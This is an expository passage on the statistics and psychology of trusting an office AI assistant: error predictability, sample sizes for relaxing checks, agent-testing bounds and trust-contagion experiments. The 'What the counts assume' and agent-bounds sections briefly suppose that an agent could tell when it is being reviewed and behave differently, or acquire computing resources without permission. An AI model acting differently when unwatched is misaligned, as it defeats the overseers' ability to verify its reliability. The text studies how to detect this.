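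As players learned, their earnings moved closer to those of an ideal player who knew the error boundary from the start. One player's Marvin failed on all small circles. After a costly mistake, she began overriding it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She started overriding those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that the colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. The correct rule had just two conditions, and each object had only three visible features.

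Players earned less when the error boundary had two conjunctions instead of one, and generally less as the number of visible features rose. But with a single conjunction and a fixed number of features, they earned more when the boundary had more conditions. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors became more specific. This result complicates their advice to build systems with parsimonious error boundaries, because an extra condition makes a boundary less parsimonious by their definition.

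They also varied stochasticity. In three versions, Marvin never failed on objects outside the description and failed on 100, 85 or 70 percent of those inside it. The share of players who chose the best action rose over time in all three, although more randomness made learning harder. The 70 percent version had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half the players trusted it. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85 percent of objects inside the description and 15 percent of those outside, and the share of players who chose the best action stayed close to half.

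The pay may explain part of that last result. With a 15 percent error rate, accepting a recommendation outside the description earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there, so players had less reason to work out the rule. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably removed some who tried and failed to learn. Players found out after every round whether they had been right, but the office manager may learn of a wrong payment weeks later, so she should expect to learn more slowly.

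### An entropy ratio for unpredictable errors

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, can express how unpredictable a function's errors are. If a function errs with probability *e*, the entropy of its errors is

*H*(*e*) = −*e* log<sub>2</sub> *e* − (1 − *e*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when the user is certain whether an output is right and reaches its maximum of 1 when right and wrong are equally likely. An error rate of 10 percent gives an entropy of 0.469 bits.

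Now suppose the user can sort inputs into groups before deciding whether to rely on the function. The entropy that remains is the average of the groups' entropies, weighted by their size. Dividing it by the overall entropy gives a ratio between 0 and 1:

ambiguity = (entropy of errors given what the user can see) / (entropy of errors overall)

Suppose the office assistant gets 10 percent of its summaries wrong, and a tenth of the messages have attachments, which the manager can see. If half the errors are in summaries of those messages, the error rate is 50 percent with attachments (1 bit) and 5.6 percent without (0.310 bits). The remaining entropy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.310 = 0.379 bits, and the ratio is 0.81. The table compares this case with the two extremes and shows the best policy for each, with its average value per message, under the costs assumed earlier for summaries.

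| Errors that fall on the visible tenth | Entropy left (bits) | Ratio | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | Leave off for attachments, rely unchecked on the rest | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.379 | 0.81 | Leave off for attachments, rely unchecked on the rest | 0.65 |
| A tenth (no pattern) | 0.469 | 1 | Check every summary | 0.62 |

The function is 90 percent reliable in every row, so the rows differ only in how well the manager can predict its errors. The division matters because entropy also falls when errors become rarer. A payments function that makes one error in 1,000, with no visible pattern, has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, but its ratio is still 1.

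This ratio is an illustration, not an established index of functional ambiguity. Statisticians use one minus the ratio, called the uncertainty coefficient, to describe how well one variable predicts another.

The ratio is a poor guide to how much checking a function needs. When it falls from 1 to 0.81, the manager goes from checking every summary to checking none, because the error rate on messages without attachments is now just low enough for unchecked use. A further fall to 0 doesn't change her policy. Entropy measures predictability in general, while her decision depends only on whether each group's error rate is low enough for unchecked use.

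In the Marvin game, the ratio at least puts the versions in a sensible order. This calculation assumes that a quarter of the objects fit the description. The ratio is then 0 for the version without chance, 0.20 and 0.33 for the versions with failure rates of 85 and 70 percent, and 0.67 for the version in which Marvin also fails outside the description. If the share of objects is the same in every version, Marvin would be more reliable at a ratio of 0.33 than at 0, because it would make fewer errors inside the description and none outside. People still found it harder to learn when to trust Marvin in the 0.33 version.

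But the ratio measures only stochasticity. It is 0 for any deterministic error boundary, whether its description has one conjunction or two, even though players did worse with two. To account for that difficulty, a researcher would have to measure what users learn, for example by comparing their earnings with those of someone who knows the boundary, as Bansal and colleagues did.

The ratio can also be badly wrong in small samples. Suppose the manager sorts past invoices by supplier, amount, date and layout until each one is alone in its group. Each group then has a single known result, so the ratio is 0, even though she has learned nothing that would help with the next invoice. She should sort one set of invoices and test her predictions on another.

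The same calculation works for modes. If "deal with this invoice" leads to a summary 80 percent of the time and a payment 20 percent of the time, the manager faces 0.72 bits of uncertainty about what will happen. That falls to 0 if the assistant announces its choice first and she reads the announcement. The A320 displayed its active mode, so the entropy calculated from everything on the displays would have been 0 for the Strasbourg flight. "What the user can see" therefore has to mean what users notice in practice.

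In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues propose measuring the uncertainty that people perceive. In their account, uncertainty grows with the gap between an observer's mental model of how a system should behave and what the observer sees. If a robot pours water awkwardly, people doubt that it will fill the glass. They also suggest that transparency, human oversight and beliefs about whether people or the machine made the rules affect perceived uncertainty. The proposal concerns whole systems, and perceived uncertainty could differ a lot from the ambiguity of a function's errors. A robot with smoother movements might spill just as often, at equally unpredictable times. Comparing perceived uncertainty with the entropy ratio would show whether users realize how unpredictable the errors are.

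### What counts as a correct result

Reliability has a definite value only if people agree on what is correct. People mostly agree on what makes a payment correct, at least about the amount and the account, but they may disagree on what makes a summary correct.

Researchers usually measure such agreement by having two people judge the same outputs independently. Suppose the manager and the owner each review 100 summaries. Both accept 84 and both reject 4, and each accepts 6 that the other rejects. They agree on 88 percent, which sounds high, but each accepts 90 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent even if their verdicts were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

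κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

Each reviewer alone would put the function's reliability at 90 percent. It falls to 84 percent if a good summary has to satisfy both reviewers, and rises to 96 percent if satisfying either is enough. The threshold for relying on summaries unchecked was 93.75 percent, so whether the manager should check them depends on which standard applies. Reviewing another 10,000 summaries wouldn't settle this, but agreeing on a written rule might, such as one requiring a summary to mention every amount and deadline. The reliability she then measures will cover only what the rule mentions.

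Agreement is hard to measure when errors are rare. If two reviewers each reject a different payment out of 100, they agree on 98 percent of payments and kappa is slightly below 0. The low kappa is fair because they agreed on no errors, but it depends on only two payments. The firm would need many more disputed cases to estimate kappa properly.

A task's subjectivity may also affect how people judge a function over time. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people reviewed a system's outputs over three rounds. The system never changed and was right 80 percent of the time in every round, but some participants believed it was learning from their corrections.

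In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which the system had tried to find human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected it by drawing or deleting boxes. Participants overall rated the system as less accurate in the third round than in the first, and those who corrected the boxes thought it had changed more for the worse than the others did. According to the abstract, giving feedback also reduced trust, but the trust ratings in this experiment did not differ significantly between the groups. The claim fits an earlier study by the same researchers, which this experiment extended.

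The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could replace those words with their own choices, though reasonable people differ on which words to choose. The type of feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust. This time, participants thought the system was becoming more accurate.

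Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting plain mistakes makes errors more memorable, while giving an opinion feels more like shaping the system. They acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly. The experiments also differed in the kind of material and in whether the system gave reasons for its answers. Perceived accuracy rose even among participants who gave no feedback, so giving subjective feedback can't be the whole cause. Seeing the system's five words may have made its answers more convincing. Although the choice of words was subjective, whether a passage came from a history book was a matter of fact, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks in which people disagree on whether the output itself is correct.

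People's impressions of accuracy gradually fell in one task and rose in the other, while the true accuracy stayed the same. If summaries seem to be getting better, a manager should count the errors before relaxing her checks.

### Ambiguity in general-purpose models

These measures need a list of modes, a list of visible features and a standard of correctness. The A320's designers could list every autopilot mode, and the Marvin game had only a few features. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, has one text box, and the user's wording largely determines which function it performs. Two people who divide its work into functions differently will get different figures for its ambiguity.

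The choice of features causes a similar problem. Requests differ in length, language, subject, phrasing and many other ways, and there is no agreed list of which differences matter. If an analyst omits the feature that explains the errors, the errors will look random and the ratio will be too high, but including too many features leaves too few examples in each group for a reliable estimate. Meanwhile, users guess about abilities that haven't been tested. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with AI.

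Developers can sometimes do the sorting for the user. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users "behavior descriptions" of how a system performs on particular groups of inputs. For the payments function, a developer might report that accuracy is much lower on invoices from new suppliers. The manager could then focus her checks on those invoices, but only if the developer had thought to test that group.

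Updates can also make a measurement obsolete. Suppose the old version of the payments function handled 900 of 1,000 test invoices correctly and the new version handles 950. The new version might get all 100 of the old failures right but fail on 50 invoices that the old one handled correctly. It is more reliable overall, but the manager would have to resume checking invoices that she had good reason to stop checking. Bansal and colleagues report from an earlier study that such an update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together, even though the AI alone has improved. They measure the problem by the share of previously correct cases that remain correct, here 850 out of 900, or 94 percent.

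## Statistics of how much monitoring justifies trust

Given the costs assumed earlier, the office manager can stop checking summaries if they are right more than 93.75 percent of the time, and payments if they are right more than 99.975 percent of the time. She doesn't know how reliable either function is, so she has to watch each one for long enough that luck would be an unlikely explanation for a good record.

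### How many correct outputs are enough

Suppose a function's errors are independent, meaning that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely. A function with reliability *p* then gets *n* outputs right in a row with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians commonly dismiss luck as an explanation when its probability is 5 percent or less. Requiring *p*<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

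*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*)

The manager needs 47 correct summaries in a row to support a reliability of at least 0.9375 with 95 percent confidence, and 11,982 correct payments in a row to support 0.99975. A firm that makes 1,000 payments a year would take about 12 years to make that many. Dividing 3 by the highest acceptable error rate gives almost the same sample sizes.

Here, "95 percent confidence" means that if the function's reliability were below the threshold, a clean record this long would occur at most 5 percent of the time. This differs from a 95 percent probability that the function is good enough, which also depends on how plausible that was before monitoring began.

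Allowing one error makes the test much longer. The probability of at most one error in *n* outputs is *p*<sup>*n*</sup> + *n*(1 − *p*)*p*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which falls to 5 percent after 75 summaries or about 19,000 payments. She has to choose in advance how many errors to allow. If she aims for 47 clean summaries and extends the test to 75 only when she sees an error, a summariser exactly at the threshold will pass 7.3 percent of the time instead of 5.

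Bayesian statistics gives the probability that the function is good enough, but it needs a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each reliability is before any outputs are checked. A uniform prior treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* correct outputs and no errors, the probability that the reliability is at least *p* is then 1 − *p*<sup>*n*+1</sup>, so the manager needs 46 summaries instead of 47. The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because it gives the payments function only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being good enough before she has seen any payments.

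The 95 percent standard is also a choice. A manager who decides purely by expected value needs only the average of her beliefs about the reliability to reach the threshold. Under the uniform prior, that average is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which reaches the thresholds after 14 correct summaries or about 4,000 correct payments. Requiring 95 percent confidence is stricter, which is sensible if she doubts the prior or the firm couldn't survive a mistake.

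### Errors that the checks miss

These counts assume that the manager notices every error. If she catches only a share *d* of them, the chance that any one output produces an error she sees is *d*(1 − *p*), and the formula becomes

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*(1 − *p*))

| Claim | Outputs needed, *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries at least 0.9375 reliable | 47 | 59 | 351 |
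| Payments at least 0.999 reliable | 2,995 | 3,744 | 22,026 |
| Payments at least 0.99975 reliable | 11,982 | 14,978 | 88,109 |

A detection rate of 0.136 is realistic for people whose attention drifts while monitoring a machine that seldom fails. At that rate, the threshold for unchecked payments is only 0.999, but the manager would need more payments to show that the system meets it than to show 0.99975 with good checks.

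The worst case is when a manager overestimates how many errors she catches. Suppose she believes she catches 80 percent of errors, sees none in 14,978 payments, and concludes that the function errs less than once in 4,000 payments. If she really catches 13.6 percent, she can rule out only error rates above about one in 680, and a function with that error rate would lose the firm money.

She could measure *d* by having a colleague slip wrong payments into the queue and counting how many she stops. A small trial would give only a rough estimate, since catching 16 of 20 is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if the real ones include forgeries.

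What the manager writes down also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log shows that the monitor failed but not in which way, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously. The manager's log should therefore distinguish a late payment from one sent to the wrong account. Salako and Muhammad also point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Likewise, a payment she blocks counts as an error only if she later finds out that it was wrong.

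### Self-driving cars and the limits of testing

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars, with miles in place of outputs. Their benchmark was the record of American drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Miles for crashes |
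|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, the bottom row's figure for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles.

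A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But testing on public roads would expose other people to the risk that the test is meant to rule out. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release. They recommend adding simulations and pilot studies, and writing regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

Aircraft software raises the same problem in a more extreme form, because a common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing has a probability of *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failing. It therefore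 has even odds of matching its past record. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Similarly, after 12 clean years of payments, a manager who started from the uniform prior should expect a roughly even chance of another 12.

Fixing errors as they appear doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing tends to find frequent faults first. The rare ones that remain take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

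Some readers took the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Faster computers have made long simulated tests much quicker to run, but other doubts then matter more, including whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if each output is correct, can be trusted. The firm could run 12,000 old invoices through the assistant overnight and compare the results with what it paid at the time. But if one in 1,000 of those old payments was wrong, the comparison couldn't establish an error rate of one in 4,000 unless somebody investigated every mismatch, and it would miss any mistake that the old payment and the assistant shared.

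Engineers can also remove the need for such high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safeguards had to provide any further protection. The bank limit on transfers would be such a safeguard for the office assistant. With the limit, checking stops being worthwhile above a reliability of 0.95, so the manager needs 59 clean payments to justify stopping the checks, rather than 12,000.

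### Using what is known before the test

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they monitor it, such as a verified part of the design or similar systems that have worked. But a Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in that much detail. Engineers have to make up the rest, and when failures are very rare, those made-up details can determine the result.

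Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the system meets its design goal." Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one leads to the least confidence in the final claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that for their version of the problem the worst prior puts all the belief on just two values. In a test without failures, one is a system that only just meets its goal and the other is a system that only just misses the requirement, since that is the unacceptable system hardest to tell from a good one. If *g* is the reliability the designers aimed for, *p* the reliability the user requires and θ the prior confidence that the system reaches *g*, then after *n* correct outputs

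confidence = θ*g*<sup>*n*</sup> / (θ*g*<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's problem, with a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent confident beforehand that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident beforehand needs 476 million.

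The same calculation works for payments. Suppose the vendor aimed for one error in 40,000 payments and the manager requires no more than one in 4,000. She needs about 3,300 error-free payments if she starts with 90 percent confidence that the vendor met its goal, and about 23,000 if she starts with 10 percent. Most of the reduction in the number of payments needed therefore comes from her prior confidence, which she has to base on something other than the vendor's marketing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a car could rest on a simple backup system that doesn't use machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. For the assistant, a short program that blocks transfers to accounts not on an approved list might provide similar grounds for confidence.

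The conservative method can never support a claim better than the design goal, however long the test, because the assessor has expressed no belief about anything better. It also requires much more testing after a failure. To show a rate of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor using this method with 90 percent prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles, while one with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion.

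### Relaxing checks in stages

A manager who fixes the length of her test in advance wastes effort if the function is obviously good or obviously bad. Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets her look at the evidence after every output without increasing the chance of a wrong decision. She compares two hypotheses, for instance that the summaries are 99 percent or only 93.75 percent reliable, and keeps a running score. Each correct summary adds ln(0.99/0.9375), or 0.054, because the more reliable function is slightly more likely to produce one. Each error subtracts ln(0.0625/0.01), or 1.83. If she accepts a 5 percent risk of a wrong decision under either hypothesis, she relaxes her checks when the score reaches 2.94 and ends the test without relaxing them when it falls to −2.94.

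If she finds no errors, she reaches the upper limit after 55 summaries, eight more than in the fixed test. In return, she can continue after an error, which adds about 34 to the number of correct summaries she needs. The test ends if she finds two errors among the first 15 summaries.

An overseer who relaxes the checks might still check a random tenth of the outputs, mainly to find out whether the function has changed. In the 1960s, the engineering psychologist John Senders analysed the similar problem of an operator who has to watch several dials. He used a theorem from communications engineering, by which an observer can reconstruct a signal only by sampling it at least twice as often as its fastest component repeats. An operator should therefore look more often at dials whose readings change quickly. Senders's rule doesn't account for the harm a missed change would do.

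A simple model for the assistant adds the cost. Suppose that with probability *h* per output something changes and the function starts making errors, and that the manager returns to full checking as soon as she catches one. If she checks a share *s* of outputs, an average of 1/(*sd*) − 1 errors get past her first, each costing *L*. More checking reduces that loss but costs *c* per check. The total is lowest when

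*s* = √(*hL* / (*cd*))

If such a change happens once in 1,000 summaries, she should check about one summary in six (using *d* = 0.8 and the costs from before). If the payments function changes just as often, the formula gives a share above 1, so she should check every payment. Checking one payment in four would be enough only if changes came once in 100,000 payments. Because the share grows with the square root of the cost of an error, a hundredfold increase in that cost calls for ten times as much checking.

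Someone who follows a rule like this will still miss errors, because even the best sampling schedule leaves gaps. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued around 2000 that a missed fault therefore doesn't prove an operator was complacent. The fair test is whether the operator looked less often than the best schedule required.

Space agencies have a staged scheme of a different kind. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, describe two nine-point scales that a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office drew up for spacecraft that make their own decisions. One scale rates how mature the technology is. The other rates trust by who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and under what conditions:

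| Trust levels | Whose judgement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The designer | The concept, then performance of the task |
| 3–4 | A tester | One set of conditions, then several, including some that could cause errors |
| 5–7 | An operator | Simulation, then a relevant environment, then real operations |
| 8 | An operator | Several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | Several conditions |

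Hobbs and colleagues also describe ways to gain trust gradually during a mission. Operators can let the software choose actions without carrying them out. They did this with AEGIS, which plans scientific observations on Mars rovers, and let it carry out more of the planning steps before it performed an observation. Test spacecraft can also practise close manoeuvres while 50 kilometres apart if each receives data that places the other 1 kilometre away.

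The manager could copy this by having the assistant prepare payments without sending them, then letting it pay small invoices from familiar suppliers. However, she couldn't use the trust scale to decide when to move on, because it has no numerical threshold for "acceptable" and doesn't specify how many trials each level needs. Salako and Muhammad summarise earlier work on confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a statistical prediction that the system will run without failure for a limited period. Under the uniform prior, 1,900 clean payments justify 95 percent confidence that the next 100 will also be clean. She could let those 100 go through, audit them afterwards, and then set a slightly larger allowance.

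### What the counts assume

The calculations so far treat errors as independent. Salako and Muhammad describe this as at best an approximation for a monitor that makes one decision after another in the same traffic. The same is true of invoices, because a supplier uses the same layout every month. Suppose 12,000 payments went to 300 suppliers, 40 to each, and the function always succeeds or always fails with a given supplier. The manager then has only 300 independent observations, which support a reliability of about 0.99 instead of 0.99975. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases by giving the system a separate probability of failing immediately after a failure.

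The calculations also assume that future inputs resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. If 5 percent of the 12,000 clean payments went to new suppliers, only 600 observations bear on new suppliers. They support a reliability of 0.995, which is too low even for checked use. Fraud is a bigger problem, because a criminal looks for invoices that the function gets wrong, and these may not resemble a random sample of past invoices.

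After a software update, years of monitoring may no longer justify trust. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death receives new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. At 99 percent certainty, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80 percent, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor's strong prior confidence applied only to the old version. The manager probably couldn't even finish her test before an update, since it would take 12 years and no vendor is likely to leave a language model unchanged for that long. Her only practical way to collect enough evidence is probably to rerun stored invoices after each update, although this relies on old inputs and old answers.

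Finally, the function has to behave the same way when nobody is monitoring it. A conventional payments program cannot react to an approval step that comes after its work. An AI agent may be able to, because the instructions and files it reads could reveal whether a person will review the payment. People may also change their behavior, for example by preparing invoices more carefully during a trial. No number of observed payments can rule out such differences. To detect them, the manager would have to let some payments go out unreviewed and then audit a random selection that neither the staff nor the software could predict.

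### Applying the bounds to AI agents

Developers of AI agents often want to show that an agent can't do something, such as acquire computing resources without permission. Successes are rare, so they divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and see whether it ever gets past. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what developers can conclude when the agent fails every time. In their example, an agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones, and the developer wants 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1 percent. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support that claim for up to 169 attempts in deployment, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it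 for only 10.

Similarly, an office assistant that can retry a blocked payment gets another chance with each attempt, so limiting retries may be more useful than running a longer test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test. They acknowledge that the test doesn't check this assumption, so behaviour that changes when nobody is watching could invalidate the result.

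Comparing agents takes even more data than testing one. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) examines how many runs it takes to certify the best action for an agent to take to recover from a failure. When success rates differed by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action were enough in 97.9 percent of cases. When they differed by 6 points, 512 runs per action were enough in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. Differences of 5 to 10 points are typical, so most current evaluations are too small to certify a winner.

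Repeated runs of the same tasks also provide less information than an equal number of runs on different tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation in an agent's behaviour from uncertainty about its average score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 percent of runs. If it has a 90 percent chance of success on every run of every task, it has only a 43 percent chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row. If it always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the other, that chance is 90 percent. In the second case, running 100 tasks ten times each yields only 100 independent observations.

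A firm also cannot assume that a newer model needs less testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found that overall reliability had barely improved over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy had risen. The paper counts consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures as parts of reliability.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proposes a single reliability level for each combination of agent and task, which a firm could use to decide whether to deploy the agent. The evaluator asks the system the same question several times and builds a score from how often each answer appears, without needing access to the model's internals. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction and holds for small samples and any distribution of the data, but only if later cases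 come from the same source as those used for calibration. A firm that calibrated the assistant on domestic invoices and then took on foreign suppliers would have to calibrate it again.

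## Laboratory studies of trust when one component fails

When the office assistant pays the wrong supplier, the manager has to decide whether to trust its summaries less as well. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision since the 1990s, mostly with simulated factories and aircraft. They usually write about components, which are the separate automated parts of a system and may each have several functions. Trust is component-specific if people judge each component by its own record, and system-wide if one component's failure lowers their trust in the others. The early factory experiments mostly found component-specific trust, the later aircraft experiments mostly found system-wide trust, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

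### Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, asked operators to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation for a replication and describes how it works. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a three-way valve sorts the heated milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, cooler milk goes back to be heated again, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. Operators set the heating by hand but could run the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

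The pump could run at a different rate from the one requested, or display a different rate from the true one. In the replication, each kind of error was either constant (10 percent too high) or random. After every run, operators marked their trust on a 100-millimetre line, with separate questions about the pump as a whole, the accuracy of its response and the accuracy of its display.

Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component. For instance, an operator who doubted the pump's display might also doubt that the pump would run at the requested rate. But distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant, or to other systems. Jieun Lee reports that the original experiment found no significant effect for the three-way valve.

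Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators watched the automation more when they trusted it less, and preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. Distrust that spreads to a good function can therefore cause a lot of unnecessary work.

The replication gives little support to the finding that loss of trust in one function spreads to another, but doesn't refute it. Twelve students took part, and the analysis excluded three who let the plant crash. Average trust in the pump as a whole was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. But the separate ratings of the pump's response and its display did not differ significantly between conditions, so there was no clear loss of trust in either function that could have spread to the other. The faults may have been too mild, since operators still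 pasteurised at least 88 percent of the milk, on average, in every condition.

In an online atlas of replications, FORRT lists a 2021 attempt by Lee and colleagues to replicate *Trust in automation. Part II* as failed. That paper is apparently the journal version of this experiment. The verdict mostly concerns which beliefs about a machine best predict trust in it as operators gain experience. This was Jieun Lee's main question, and the answer differed from the original. Lee didn't ask operators about their trust in the valve, so the replication couldn't test whether distrust stays confined to one component.

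Lee and Moray's experiments with a similar plant had the same result as the original on that point. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) summarise the result in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. When one of three subsystems occasionally failed and the other two worked perfectly, trust in one could change without trust in the others changing.

### Two, four and eight gauges

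The aircraft experiments gave operators a row of gauges, each with its own automated aid that advised whether the gauge showed a fault. Operators could accept or ignore the advice. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the aids were 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable in Keller and Rice's journal article, which probably describes the same experiment.

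Keller and Rice concluded that people combined their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability instead of evaluating each aid separately. Suppose one aid is always right, the other is right 75 percent of the time, and an operator merges them completely. She will treat both as 87.5 percent reliable. She will therefore trust the good aid too little, which is the effect most of this research is about, and the bad one too much. In the office, the equivalent mistake would be to let payments through because the summaries have been good.

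With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system, which may be why people judged the whole system by it. *Using system-wide trust theory to make predictions about dependence* (Rice and Geels, 2010) therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. It also dropped the tracking task, and its unreliable aid missed faults instead of raising false alarms. Participants still trusted the aids as a single system rather than individually.

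Telling people about the aids did not eliminate system-wide trust. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, again used four gauges, with aids that were either 70 or 100 percent reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but people's rates of agreement with each aid still showed a largely system-wide strategy. Lopez and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2016 study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw. Feedback on every component stopped people from trusting all of them equally, but an unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

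Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013), in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, used up to eight gauges. One aid was either 70 or 100 percent reliable, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. Even with eight gauges, people grouped the aids together, and false alarms had a stronger effect than misses. If people had averaged the aids, distrust should have spread much less, because one bad aid among eight would reduce their overall estimate only to 96.25 percent, compared with 85 percent if it were one of two.

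The conference paper *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) divides the effect into two kinds of behaviour, following Meyer. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is assuming that all is well when there is no alarm. False alarms from one aid did more harm than misses to both kinds of behaviour towards the seven perfect aids, although one would expect false alarms to damage mainly compliance and misses to damage mainly reliance.

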